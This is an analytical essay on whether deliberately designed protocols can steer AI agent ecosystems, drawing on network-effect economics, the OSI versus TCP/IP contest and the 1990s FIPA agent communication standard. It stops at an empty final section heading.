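# Can deliberately designed standards steer an emerging ecosystem of AI agents?

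## What it takes for a standard to steer a technology

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions with some independence, such as calling tools, sending messages or buying things. When agents from different makers deal with one another, or with websites and payment systems, both sides need a protocol, a common set of rules for the messages they exchange. Several companies have published protocols for agents. For example, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different makers can work together.

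Companies and standards bodies hope that well-designed protocols will also make agents safer. For example, if every agent had to prove whom it acts for, a shop or a bank could turn away those that cannot. This hope assumes that the people who write a standard can use it to steer a technology, rather than just write down choices the market has already made. People have tested that assumption many times with older technologies.

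For agents, many of those choices are still open. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, found leading companies duplicating one another's work and building closed designs that keep agents from working across systems. A rule is easy to change while few products depend on it, and it gets harder to change with every product that does. Unfortunately, that early period is also when designers know least about how people will use the technology.

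### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a written specification that independent parties can implement so that their products work together. A designed standard is written with an aim in mind, before the practice it describes becomes widespread. A convention is a practice that spreads because people or programs copy one another, like the old habit of starting web addresses with "www", and it needs no author. A de facto standard is a specification that most of the market uses although no formal body has approved it. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways products come to work together. Firms may each adopt a technology separately, negotiate in a standards organization, follow a leader, or rely on converters and use several systems at once.

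The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops internet protocols in working groups that anyone may join. It publishes its documents in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), some of which are standards while others only inform or advise. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does similar work for the web, with companies, universities and other organizations as its members. It calls its finished specifications Recommendations, and browser makers decide whether to implement them.

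The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one for each country, which vote on standards for nearly every industry, from the dimensions of shipping containers to information security management. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement, cryptography and technical guidance. Federal agencies must follow some of its standards, while private companies mostly do so by choice. The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects and gives them a legal home, funding and rules for making decisions. A company that moves a project there gives up some control over it, which can reassure competitors who would hesitate to build on a rival's design.

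None of these bodies can make anyone use what it publishes, except NIST, which has authority over federal agencies. When a standard has force, it is usually because a government or a powerful company requires others to use it.

### Critical mass and lock-in

A voluntary standard spreads only if it is worth adopting, which depends heavily on who else has adopted it. Economists use the term "network effect" for the value each user gains when others join.

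Suppose a standard costs a firm 10 to adopt and is worth 2 by itself, plus 1 for each other adopter. The firm covers its cost once 8 others have adopted. In a market of 100 such firms, each would get a value of 101 if all of them adopted, yet all 100 can wait indefinitely because none covers its cost by adopting first. Eight is the critical mass in this market, the number of adopters after which the remaining firms gain enough to adopt without outside pressure. If the standard were worth 10 by itself, the first firm would cover its cost and adopt without waiting for others, and the second would get a value of 11.

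*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models a market in which a product is worth more to each buyer when more people use it. A buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer apart from its network, and v(y) is the value of a network that the buyer expects to have y users. Because buyers act on expectations, the same market can settle in several ways, each of which fulfills the expectations that led to it. If buyers expect a seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that leading firms will welcome a common standard. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even where it would raise total welfare, while firms with small networks tend to favor it.

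Once a standard has spread, its installed base (the products and users already committed to it) makes it hard to replace. Suppose 60 firms use standard A. Standard B is worth 20 more to each firm, switching costs 15, and each other firm on the same standard is worth 1. If all 60 switched together, each would gain 5. A firm that switches alone gains 20, pays 15 and loses 59 partners, for a net loss of 54. Each firm that has already switched reduces that loss by 2, because it adds a partner on B and removes one from A. So a firm breaks even only when 27 others have already switched.

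*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) found that when such a transition has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the costs of incompatibility. The result can be "excess inertia", in which users stay with the old standard although a move would serve them better. The paper also found that the opposite can happen. In the example, once 40 firms have left, each of the remaining 20 has 19 partners on A, down from 59. Those firms are stranded, and as a result a market can develop "excess momentum" toward a new standard.

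The economic case for acting early is that putting a safety rule into a standard before anyone has built on it spares every later user the cost of 15. The rule may still raise the cost of adoption. In the first example, raising that cost from 10 to 12 raises the number of firms needed from 8 to 10.

### How often the worse standard wins

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether markets lock in inferior standards, often using the typewriter keyboard as their example. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to an inventor's efforts to stop typebars from jamming. By the 1890s other machines had solved that problem, but instructors were already teaching touch typing on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. David concluded that competition had pushed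 the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which switching typists to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

*Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the dispute, uses numbers to illustrate a general model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters.

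In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They judged the experiments behind David's claim dubious and put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. They later criticized Arthur's model too, arguing that people look ahead and that whoever owns technique B can sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money afterwards. In their view, if an inferior standard still survives, it does so because replacing it would cost more than the benefit, so it makes little sense to call the outcome inefficient.

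In the QWERTY case, Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about efficiency. Puffert, a former research assistant to David who agrees with him on much else, accepts their claim that switching layouts would not be worthwhile. But he disputes that history made no difference, and points out that they never showed typewriter makers offering instruction on other layouts while QWERTY was taking over.

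Britain's coal wagons are a stronger case for David's side. Puffert cites the historian Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. Yet the small ones survived until the state took over both railways and mines after the Second World War. The mines owned many of the wagons, regulation protected the owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

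Both camps accept that switching costs can keep an inferior standard in use. They disagree about whether that counts as a market failure, and about how often someone with foresight and a stake in the better technique will step in. The second disagreement matters more for safety, because Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy depends on an owner who can profit from the better standard. Such an owner may be hard to find when a safety feature mostly benefits outsiders.

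### The engineers' own list

Drawing on practical experience, the internet engineers Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared eight cases in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF on the internet's long-term design. They called a protocol successful if it met its original goals and was widely deployed.

At the start, it mattered most that a protocol filled a real need and that people could deploy it in steps, so that early adopters gained something while the rest of the internet ignored it. Network address translation, which lets many machines share one internet address, immediately benefited whoever installed it. Multicast, which sends one stream to many receivers, needed support from every router along the path when it crossed between providers' networks, and it never took hold across providers. In the worked example's terms,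 address translation was worth 10 to its first user and multicast was worth 2.

Where rival protocols were otherwise comparable, freely available code and specifications often decided which one succeeded. The internet protocol IPv4 beat Novell's IPX, which arguably had the better initial design, because anyone could get working IPv4 code. Good technical design, security and an open process for maintaining the specification seemed to matter little for initial success. HTTP, the web's protocol, succeeded even though it started out with no way to protect a credit card number. Attackers tend to ignore a protocol until it has enough users to be worth attacking, and in many of these cases the IETF improved a protocol only after its success was certain.

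The finding that design quality hardly affects early adoption is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a protocol will spread because it is safe. The evidence is thin in that Thaler and Aboba chose the eight cases themselves and judged them in hindsight, and they note that failed designs sometimes had the same strengths. But the finding ran against their interests, since the IETF concentrates on design quality. They also thought that an average protocol needs 5 to 10 years before it can be declared a failure, so it is too soon to write off any of the agent protocols of 2024 and 2025.

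In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, Thaler (2017) argues that replacing a protocol already in use should bring each party more benefits than costs, since an overall gain does not help a party that loses. More often, parties benefit only after many others have switched, so each has an incentive to wait. Subsidies, free code and regulation can all help, and Bitcoin's designers went further by giving early adopters a lasting advantage over late ones. A "flag day", when everyone switches at once, is impractical when many parties have to take part, so the old and new protocols usually run side by side, perhaps for years. During that time an attacker can choose the weaker protocol, or force its use by pretending not to support the stronger one.

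### Why security protocols struggle to start

The overlap between old and new is especially awkward for a late security layer, one added after the protocol it protects is already in wide use. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) starts from the same waiting game as the first example but assumes weaker network effects, with a network's value to each user growing with the logarithm of its size. If the firm in that example valued the standard at 2 plus the natural logarithm of the number of users, it would wait for about 3,000 users instead of 8.

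Authentication, the ability to prove who sent a message, has a further difficulty. Suppose Bob can check signatures on email and receives an unsigned message that appears to be from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may well be genuine if she has never adopted signatures, and Bob cannot tell which is the case. If he accepts unsigned mail, signatures protect him from very little, and if he rejects it, he cuts himself off from everyone who has not adopted them.

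Rejecting unsigned messages raises the critical mass a standard needs. In the earlier market of 100 firms, adopting is worth 2 alone plus 1 per fellow adopter and costs 10, so the critical mass is 8 other firms. If a firm that rejects unsigned messages also loses 1 for every firm that has not adopted, its critical mass rises to 54.

Ozment and Schechter described six ways to get a security feature adopted when early adopters would gain little from it. A government or industry can require everyone to adopt it, or only enough users to reach critical mass. Designers can bundle it with something early adopters want, or aim it at organizations large enough to benefit even if no one else adopts it. Groups can agree to adopt it together, and someone can subsidize the cost.

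The spread of internet security protocols has depended heavily on the setting. SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to a remote computer, spread easily because an administrator could introduce it within one organization and get nearly the full benefit at once. Its commands also worked much like the ones they replaced. IPsec, a general scheme for encrypting internet traffic, also took hold in private company networks, but it stayed there because its use inside one company gave outsiders no reason to adopt it. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, and merchants and banks complied. Even so, by 2006 fewer than 300,000 servers held the certificates that HTTPS needs, when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

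### Three tests

To judge whether a standard steered a technology, we have to ask whether others adopted it, whether the products they deployed conformed (did what the specification says), and whether people or machines then behaved as the standard's designers wanted.

Adoption takes more than published code. Thaler and Aboba count a protocol as a failure if no mainstream product implements it, if products include it but leave it switched off, or if it is running but no application uses it. Even when a standard is widely adopted, implementers can stop following it fully, because commercial pressure leads them to drop the parts that slow them down or cost them money. Thaler advises planners to find out what people have deployed before trying to change it.

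A change in behavior is the hardest of the three to establish, since a requirement, a new product or self-interest may have caused it without help from the standard. Behavior can also stay the same when a standard has been adopted and works as specified. Merchants installed HTTPS, and their servers could prove their identity as the specification intended. But browsers still tried the insecure protocol first, and most sites used that connection to send visitors on to the secure one. Customers had to check for themselves that the protection was on, and Ozment and Schechter reported that most of them could not.

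## OSI and TCP/IP: two designed network standards

In the 1980s two families of protocols competed to connect the world's computers, and the US government required each at different times. Committees at ISO began developing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) in the late 1970s. Researchers working for the US Defense Department developed TCP/IP, which still carries the internet's traffic. TCP/IP won so completely that many engineers treat the contest as proof that working code is a better basis for a standard than a committee's plan.

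The historian Andrew Russell first told the story from the winners' side, in *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006). By his own account, he used OSI as a foil, as the internet's engineers did. Veterans of OSI then wrote to tell him what he had missed, and he interviewed several of them. His later IEEE Spectrum article, *OSI* (2013), is much more sympathetic to them.

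### How each standard was made

The designers of the rival OSI and TCP/IP standards first worked together. In 1972 engineers from the US, Britain and France formed a group to agree on an international design for packet switching, in which a network breaks a message into blocks and sends each one separately. The group favored "datagrams", a French design in which the network sets up no connection between sender and receiver. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", which imitated telephone calls and suited their existing businesses. In 1975 the group submitted a protocol to the international telephone standards body, whose telecom engineers rejected it as risky and untested.

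Vint Cerf, the group's first chairman, resigned and joined ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where he and Bob Kahn directed a small community of contractors working on TCP/IP. They tested several prototypes between 1975 and 1982 before settling on the final specification, according to the Internet Society's *Final report on TCP/IP migration in 1983* (2016).

Many of the others regrouped at ISO, which set up a committee in 1977 at the request of the British computer industry. They wanted to let machines from different makers work together and to open a market that IBM and the telephone monopolies dominated. General Motors, which had dozens of plants full of incompatible equipment, became a leading supporter.

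The committee's chairman, Charles Bachman, began with a model that divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Other committees would then write the protocols for each layer, and each document had to pass four stages of approval. Dozens of delegates from 10 countries attended the first full meeting in 1978, most of them with a product or project to protect. According to Russell's IEEE Spectrum article, IBM's representatives skillfully kept the work in line with their company's interests.

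The dispute over datagrams and virtual circuits came up again, and the delegates settled it by including both as options. This made OSI larger, and two products could both follow the standard and still not work together. From 1983 vendors and users met four times a year at US government workshops to agree on which options to use. TCP/IP's developers had less need for such compromises because they had one paying customer.

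### The switch of 1 January 1983

ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network, originally ran on a protocol called NCP. In July 1980 the Defense Communications Agency's *ARPANET Newsletter* (1980) informed sites that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had ordered all the department's networks to use standard protocols, and that TCP/IP would replace NCP. Each site had to budget for its own software.

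*NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) gave sites until January 1982 to start moving to TCP/IP and until 1 January 1983 to finish. In the meantime, relay computers running both protocols would pass mail, files and login sessions between computers that ran only one. Postel estimated the relays' load by multiplying the number of computers that ran only NCP by the number that ran only TCP/IP. The load would be 356 in January 1982, with 178 and 2 such computers, and 3,825 in September, with 85 and 45. If the original 200 computers had split evenly, it would have been 10,000. He called the estimate speculative, but it illustrates how much coexistence can load the relays midway through a transition.

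The network's operators rehearsed the change by blocking NCP for four hours in October 1982, as the trade site BTW Media recounts from the newsletters, and for longer periods in November and December. On New Year's Day 1983, Andrew Malis, who had written the code that made ARPANET's switches drop NCP packets, sat in the operations center turning off sites that lacked permission to keep using NCP. Malis (2020) recalled taking calls from unhappy managers and telling them how to apply for an exception. A list of temporary exceptions published that month had 44 entries, nearly all with an end date.

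### The purchasing rule of 1990

Two years later the government began moving toward OSI. The National Research Council (1985) reported that OSI's transport protocols would "soon" be on sale and recommended that the Defense Department move to them gradually. The department accepted the recommendation. The European Economic Community and governments across Europe, North America and Asia were also backing OSI. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) describes governments in almost every country as actively opposed to the internet, which they saw as a nonstandard American technology. That account comes from the winning side, but the breadth of OSI's support is not in dispute.

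In 1988 the Commerce Department published the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), which picked out a compatible subset of OSI's many options. From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to specify it when they bought network products. The guide *GOSIP Overview* called the rule "compulsory and binding".

In practice, GOSIP left agencies a lot of room, as Cerf and Mills (1990) showed in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, published the month the rule took effect. Cerf was by then working with NIST on fitting OSI into the internet. The rule covered new networks and major upgrades, so agencies could keep their existing equipment. They could also buy other protocols and run them on the same network. The head of an agency could waive the rule if it would interfere with the agency's mission or cost too much, and NIST had no duty to enforce it. An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI software while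 its staff went on using TCP/IP.

TCP/IP kept spreading in government. In *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994), the engineer Scott Bradner reported that the government had convened a panel to find out why, and that the panel's draft put IETF standards on an equal footing with those of the official international bodies. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement to specify GOSIP.

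### Why only one requirement worked

The Defense Department controlled an enforcement point, meaning a party or program that can refuse an interaction when a rule is not met. Every ARPANET site's traffic passed through the department's switches, so a site that ignored the deadline lost its connection. Both requirements allowed exceptions, but the people granting them had different interests. ARPANET's managers, who wanted to retire NCP, decided which sites could keep using it and for how long. Under GOSIP, each agency's head decided on that agency's own requests.

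The timing also differed. Several ARPANET computers were already using TCP/IP when Postel wrote his plan. In August 1990, Cerf and Mills described few commercial OSI products and unfinished standards for routing, network management and directories. Even Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, had given a talk in 1989 called "Is OSI Too Late?", and he received a standing ovation.

TCP/IP was also cheap. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency had paid to have it built into popular operating systems, including Berkeley Unix. Its specifications were free, while companies had to buy each paper copy of OSI's from ISO. An IBM France engineer told Russell that OSI was the more complete design but that a computing director would choose the free one. Carpenter (2025), in *Why did TCP win?*, credits software that worked, came with a full set of applications and cost nothing on Unix. In the same exchange,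 Dave Crocker, another veteran, doubted that Unix had enough users to sway the market and put more weight on the free specifications and reference software.

Russell may blame the committees too much. Chiappa (2013), writing on an internet history mailing list, found Russell's account largely accurate but thought TCP/IP's head start mattered a lot because of network effects, which worked against GOSIP from the start. By 1990 an agency that relied on OSI alone would have cut itself off from most of the people it wanted to reach. OSI had its best chance while the internet was still a research network whose managers kept commercial traffic off its main lines. That restriction lasted until 1992, but for most of that time there was little finished OSI software to buy.

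The slow adoption of IPv6 suggests that control was the most important of these causes. The internet's engineers defined IPv6, a new version of the Internet Protocol with far more addresses, in 1996. They had working code and free specifications, but nobody could switch off the old version for everyone. IPv6 carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013. Its share has grown greatly since, but the two versions still run side by side. The Internet Society drew a similar lesson from the 1983 switch, that a protocol transition can happen when the alternative is disconnection.

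### Did bottom-up beat top-down?

A government agency chose and paid the designers of TCP/IP, the Defense Department declared their work its standard, and ARPANET's managers cut off those who did not comply. Nine years later, in a 1992 talk, the internet engineer David Clark rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favor of "rough consensus and running code". His slogan is usually taken as the lesson of this history. It describes how the IETF liked to see itself, but it is a poor description of how TCP/IP took over ARPANET.

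OSI was in some ways the more democratic project, since ISO's rules let any interested party take part. Russell believes this openness caused it to fail, because it let in rivals with incompatible aims and gave them the means to delay. A chapter of his 2014 book is called *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*. According to the engineer Andrew Sullivan, quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026), its argument is that the internet's designers had to satisfy only the Defense Department.

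The IETF's own attempt to borrow from OSI is harder to interpret. In 1992 the internet's leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol as the successor to IPv4, and the engineers revolted. Russell attributed the revolt to prejudice against anything from OSI. Crocker (2013), who was on the IETF's steering group, called that a gross mischaracterization. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being chosen, and that people were angry at the leaders for picking it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.

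The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that it helps to build and test a protocol before fixing its specification. TCP/IP's developers could drop a prototype that failed, while OSI's delegates could settle a disagreement on paper by adding an option and leave implementers to deal with it. But we cannot tell from this case how much testing mattered by itself, because TCP/IP also had a single sponsor, free distribution and a network to run on, all of which OSI lacked.

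OSI and TCP/IP were both designed, so TCP/IP's success is not evidence against designing a standard in advance. TCP/IP had a sponsor who could pay for early versions and make people use the result. Someone hoping to steer AI agents with a protocol would want to know who, if anyone, could do the same.

### Security

TCP/IP as deployed in 1983 had no built-in way to prove who had sent a packet or to keep its contents secret. Its checksums catch accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters a packet can compute a new checksum to match.

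ARPANET's managers thought about security mostly in terms of who could get on the network. The Defense Communications Agency's 1980 newsletter described how someone using a New York high school's computer had broken into a Canadian firm's machine through a link between two other networks. The agency ordered sites to report such unauthorized links and began compiling a register of ARPANET's four to five thousand users. ARPA hired a contractor to develop a login system for the network's terminal access points. These measures made sense for a small network with known members, but they offered little protection once anyone could join.

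The reasons for leaving security out of the protocols are less well documented, and are known mostly from the designers' later recollections. When Clark ranked the internet's design goals in 1988, he put survival after the loss of part of the network near the top and did not list security. Cerf has said in interviews that he worked on a secure version with the National Security Agency in the 1970s but could not share it because the cryptography was classified. The internet's engineers had to add protection afterwards, and a later section examines the results.

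OSI's more deliberate process did not make protection the default either. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) included only optional security labels, such as a packet's classification level, which buyers had to request explicitly, and left the rest of security to an appendix on future work.

### What OSI left behind

One piece of OSI-era work did become essential to internet security. In 1988, the telephone standards body and ISO published X.509 as part of their joint standards for a worldwide electronic directory. X.509 defines a certificate, a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key. The directory never came about, but web browsers still use X.509 certificates to check a site's identity.

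The seven layers also survived as vocabulary. Network engineers still call a problem "layer 2" or "layer 7", although the internet does not follow the OSI model. *OSI Deprogrammer*, a book-length polemic, argues that people should stop describing the internet in OSI terms because doing so misleads them.

### Results on the three tests

TCP/IP was adopted, but the conversion ran past its deadline. A month after the conversion deadline, Smallberg (1983), in *Who Talks TCP?*, tried to connect to all 328 addresses in the official table of computers. He reached the remote login service at 183 of them and the mail service at 169. Some of the rest were switched off or belonged to networks that the Defense Department did not run. Alex McKenzie (2020), an ARPANET veteran, dated the end of the conversion to June 1983. OSI had the backing of governments and large manufacturers, but its products never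 displaced TCP/IP in everyday use.

Early TCP/IP deployments often did not conform to the standard. Postel's plan listed shortcuts that programmers had taken, such as skipping the checksum or failing to put packets back in order. In February 1983, testers tried 187 computers that had already accepted logins, this time using a different type of network address, and reached only 127. The problems were visible because sites were using the software every day. When NIST issued the second version of GOSIP in April 1991, GOSIP had been in force for eight months, but NIST's standard for testing whether products conformed was still only a proposal.

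TCP/IP also changed behavior as its designers intended, by letting computers on very different networks exchange data. GOSIP changed what agencies had to write in their purchase requests, but had much less effect on the protocols they ran. The 1995 revision kept GOSIP's main objectives of connecting machines from different manufacturers and lowering costs by widening the choice of suppliers. By then agencies could meet both with TCP/IP.

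## FIPA: the agent communication standard of the 1990s

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a group of companies and universities founded in 1996, published a standard for software agents when few existed outside research projects. OSI, by contrast, was designed to connect computers that already existed. The agents FIPA had in mind followed hand-written rules and had no language model, but their designers expected them to book travel, negotiate with one another and find services on their own. FIPA's standard is the closest precedent for today's agent protocols.

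### From KQML to FIPA

Around 1990 the US Defense Department's research agency began a project to let knowledge-based programs exchange knowledge. The project produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). A KQML message combines a message type, such as "ask-one" or "tell", with content in any language the two programs share. For example, a program can send a stock server an "ask-one" message with a query about IBM's share price, and the server can reply with a "tell" message containing the price. The idea came from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action, such as promising or ordering.

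Researchers used KQML widely, but in many dialects. Even Finin, who had helped to design KQML, reported with Labrou and Peng in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (1999) that after eight years different implementations generally could not work together. No official body maintained a specification, and research groups had little to gain from making their systems compatible with others.

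FIPA set out to provide the official specification. *A guided tour to FIPA* (Chiariglione, 1997) dates the idea to December 1995 and cites the MPEG video standards as proof that a committee could standardize a general-purpose technology. The first meeting, in April 1996, planned a set of specifications for the end of 1997. Five companies founded the association in Geneva that September. FIPA did not choose the applications the standard would serve until a meeting in October, which selected personal assistants, travel assistance, audio-visual entertainment and network management. FIPA had 56 members by June 2002, and its early participants included British Telecom, France Telecom, Siemens and NEC.

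### What FIPA specified

The following message, written in FIPA's format, is from a shop's agent that is answering a question about a price:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name shop)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name buyer))
  :content "((= (price umbrella) 12))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology rain-gear
  :protocol fipa-query
  :conversation-id buyer-0047
  :in-reply-to question-1)
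```

The first word is the message type, which FIPA called the "performative". The sender and receiver fields name the two agents, and the content field holds the statement that an umbrella costs 12. The language field identifies the formal language of the content, here FIPA's own Semantic Language. The ontology field names the shared vocabulary that defines words like "price". The protocol field names the kind of conversation, and the conversation-id field distinguishes this conversation from others happening at the same time. The in-reply-to field repeats a label that the buyer attached to its question.

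FIPA's *ACL Message Structure Specification* (2002) defined 13 message fields and made only the message type compulsory. An agent could leave out the sender to stay anonymous. The message itself did not prove that the named sender had sent it, although its envelope could carry encryption and certification data.

A companion document, the *Communicative Act Library Specification* by FIPA (2002), defined 22 message types. Four of them ("inform", "request", "confirm" and "disconfirm") were basic, and FIPA built the rest from them. To "agree", for instance, is to inform the other agent that one intends to do what it asked.

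FIPA also published interaction protocols, which set the order of messages in common kinds of conversation. It warned developers that managing without one would be "an extremely ambitious undertaking". The best-known protocol, the contract net, assigns work by competitive bidding. A manager agent sends a call for proposals to several other agents. Each one refuses or proposes terms, and the manager accepts one or more proposals and rejects the rest. Each agent whose proposal is accepted does the work and reports success or failure. FIPA's example of a call for proposals asks an agent to offer 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10.

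Agents also needed somewhere to run and a way to find one another. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) describes the platform services that FIPA originally specified: one that carried messages, one that managed agents and kept track of their names, and a directory where agents could look up the services that others offered.

### Messages defined by beliefs

KQML had spent its first few years with only an informal account of what its messages meant. FIPA gave each message type a definition in formal logic, in terms of what the sender believes and intends. When agent i informs agent j of a statement φ, the definition is:

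Condition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Here Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being sure. So the sender must believe the statement, must not think the receiver already has a view on it, and must intend the receiver to believe it. To send a "request", an agent must believe that the receiver is the one who would perform the action and has not already made it a goal. The intended effect is that the receiver performs it.

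The sender cannot count on a message having its intended effect. The receiver may distrust an "inform" or ignore a "request". FIPA pointed out that the receiver is also free to carry on with an action after a "cancel", which tells it that the sender no longer wants the action done.

The definitions fit cooperative agents much better than agents with conflicting interests. If a shop and a buyer have agreed on a price of 12 and the shop sends an "inform" repeating the price for the record, the shop breaks FIPA's rule, because it knows that the buyer already believes that is the price. FIPA also assumed that senders were sincere. In a footnote, it acknowledged that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but it put those cases outside the specification's scope.

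### The problem of checking

It is hard to test whether a product conforms to a standard defined by beliefs. Wooldridge (1999) called this the conformance testing problem in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*. Checking a message's format is trivial, but to check its meaning, a tester would have to show that the program believed the statement when it sent it. Nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to an arbitrary program. If the shop's program stores 12 in one variable and charges customers from another that holds 15, FIPA's logic does not determine which number the program believes.

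In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) objected more broadly that outsiders cannot see inside someone else's agent, and that under existing theories even its full design would not determine a unique set of beliefs. He concluded that definitions based only on mental states could not serve as a requirement on agents or their designers.

Programmers could still use the definitions as a guide despite this objection, but a customer or regulator could not have used them to show that an agent had broken the rules. FIPA acknowledged in 2002 that it had not solved conformance testing and left it to further work.

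As a remedy, Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that can be defined for any program. A program knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation that the program cannot tell apart from its present one. Suppose an agent sets a variable to 1 only when a reliable sensor detects rain, and resets it when the rain stops. Whenever the variable is 1, the agent knows that it is raining. One can then try to determine by mathematical proof whether the agent sends "inform" only for statements it knows. But the proof requires a full description of the programs, which a competitor would seldom share.

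### Commitments in place of beliefs

Singh proposed defining agents' messages by the public commitments they create. Similarly, a bidder who raises a hand at an auction is bound, whatever they meant by it, and a shopper who presses "submit" on a website authorizes a charge.

In his notation C(x, y, p) means that agent x is committed to agent y that p holds. If x informs y of p, it takes on three commitments:

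- C(x, y, p), that p is true
- C(x, y, xBp), that x believes p
- a commitment to the group in which both agents operate that x has reason to know p

An agent that sends a "promise" commits to p becoming true, to intending it to become true, and to being able to make it true. Further commitments to the group can specify what happens when an agent breaks a promise, for example by requiring a substitute.

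If a shop's agent promises delivery by Friday, the buyer can check whether the promise was kept without knowing anything about the shop's software. This is a large advantage over FIPA's definitions. But Singh accepted that agents in open systems cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere, so the commitment about belief remains hard to check. Commitments also need a record of who promised what and a group with the power to hold members to it, because the logic can describe a broken promise but does not compensate the buyer.

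FIPA did not adopt this approach. The version it made a full standard in December 2002 still defined messages by beliefs and intentions.

### Who used it

Labrou and colleagues found no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA's language as of spring 1998. According to *The First Twenty Years of Agent-Based Software Development with JADE*, developers began work that year on the Java Agent Development Framework (JADE), a toolkit for building agents, to support FIPA. JADE gave programmers a ready-made platform and message format, so they did not have to build everything from the specifications. In the early 2000s the Agentcities project linked FIPA platforms in different countries into a test network. This took the standard beyond single laboratories, but test networks attract people who already want the standard to succeed, so participation is weak evidence of demand from anyone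 else.

On 8 June 2005, the IEEE, the engineering society behind the Wi-Fi standards, accepted FIPA as its eleventh standards committee. Two years later, Poslad argued that FIPA's model had more potential than ever, because the networks and devices that agents needed were only then appearing. The commercial market that FIPA's founders had expected did not develop.

The standard survives mainly in research, teaching and systems built with toolkits such as JADE. A few new projects borrow from it. *FIPA Messaging Protocol*, a design note for a small open-source project, adopts FIPA's message types and most of its fields. Its sample message is a question about the weather in ordinary English, with no formal logic.

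### Why the market stayed small

The most basic explanation is that there were few agents to connect. Labrou and colleagues blamed KQML's incompatible versions on the lack of a real motive to fix them, and Poslad observed that most work on multi-agent systems had produced systems built by a single developer. A developer who writes both ends of a conversation can use any format. In the terms of the earlier example, FIPA's standard was worth very little to its first adopter, and no one gave that adopter another reason to use it. FIPA's members did not have to use its specifications, and FIPA had no control comparable to the Defense Department's control over ARPANET.

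Recent writers on agent protocols tend to blame complexity for FIPA's limited use, which was mostly confined to academia and defense. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) attributes this confinement to vocabularies that were hard to manage and to verbose XML, a text format for structured data. This explanation is only partly convincing, because FIPA also offered plain-text and compact binary encodings and required every agent to support only one message type, "not-understood". The formal definitions of its messages were a heavier burden. Labrou and colleagues noted that programs often could not compute the logics used in these definitions, or could not do so efficiently, and predicted that programmers would follow their own intuitive reading of "inform" and "request".

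Timing also hurt FIPA. In 1999 the same researchers warned that agent languages had developed apart from the web, that no major company had shown an interest in them, and that no internet standards body was working on them. Over the next few years large software companies backed web services, which let one program call another over the web's own protocols. A travel company could use them to query an airline's system without any theory of agents.

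Being unable to check the definitions probably limited FIPA's adoption less than it limited what adoption could achieve. Programmers who ignored the logic could still exchange messages, and Labrou and colleagues thought the lack of common services such as naming and registration would disappoint them more. But even a widely adopted FIPA standard could not have made agents honest, because no one could have identified the dishonest ones.

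### What returned in the 2020s

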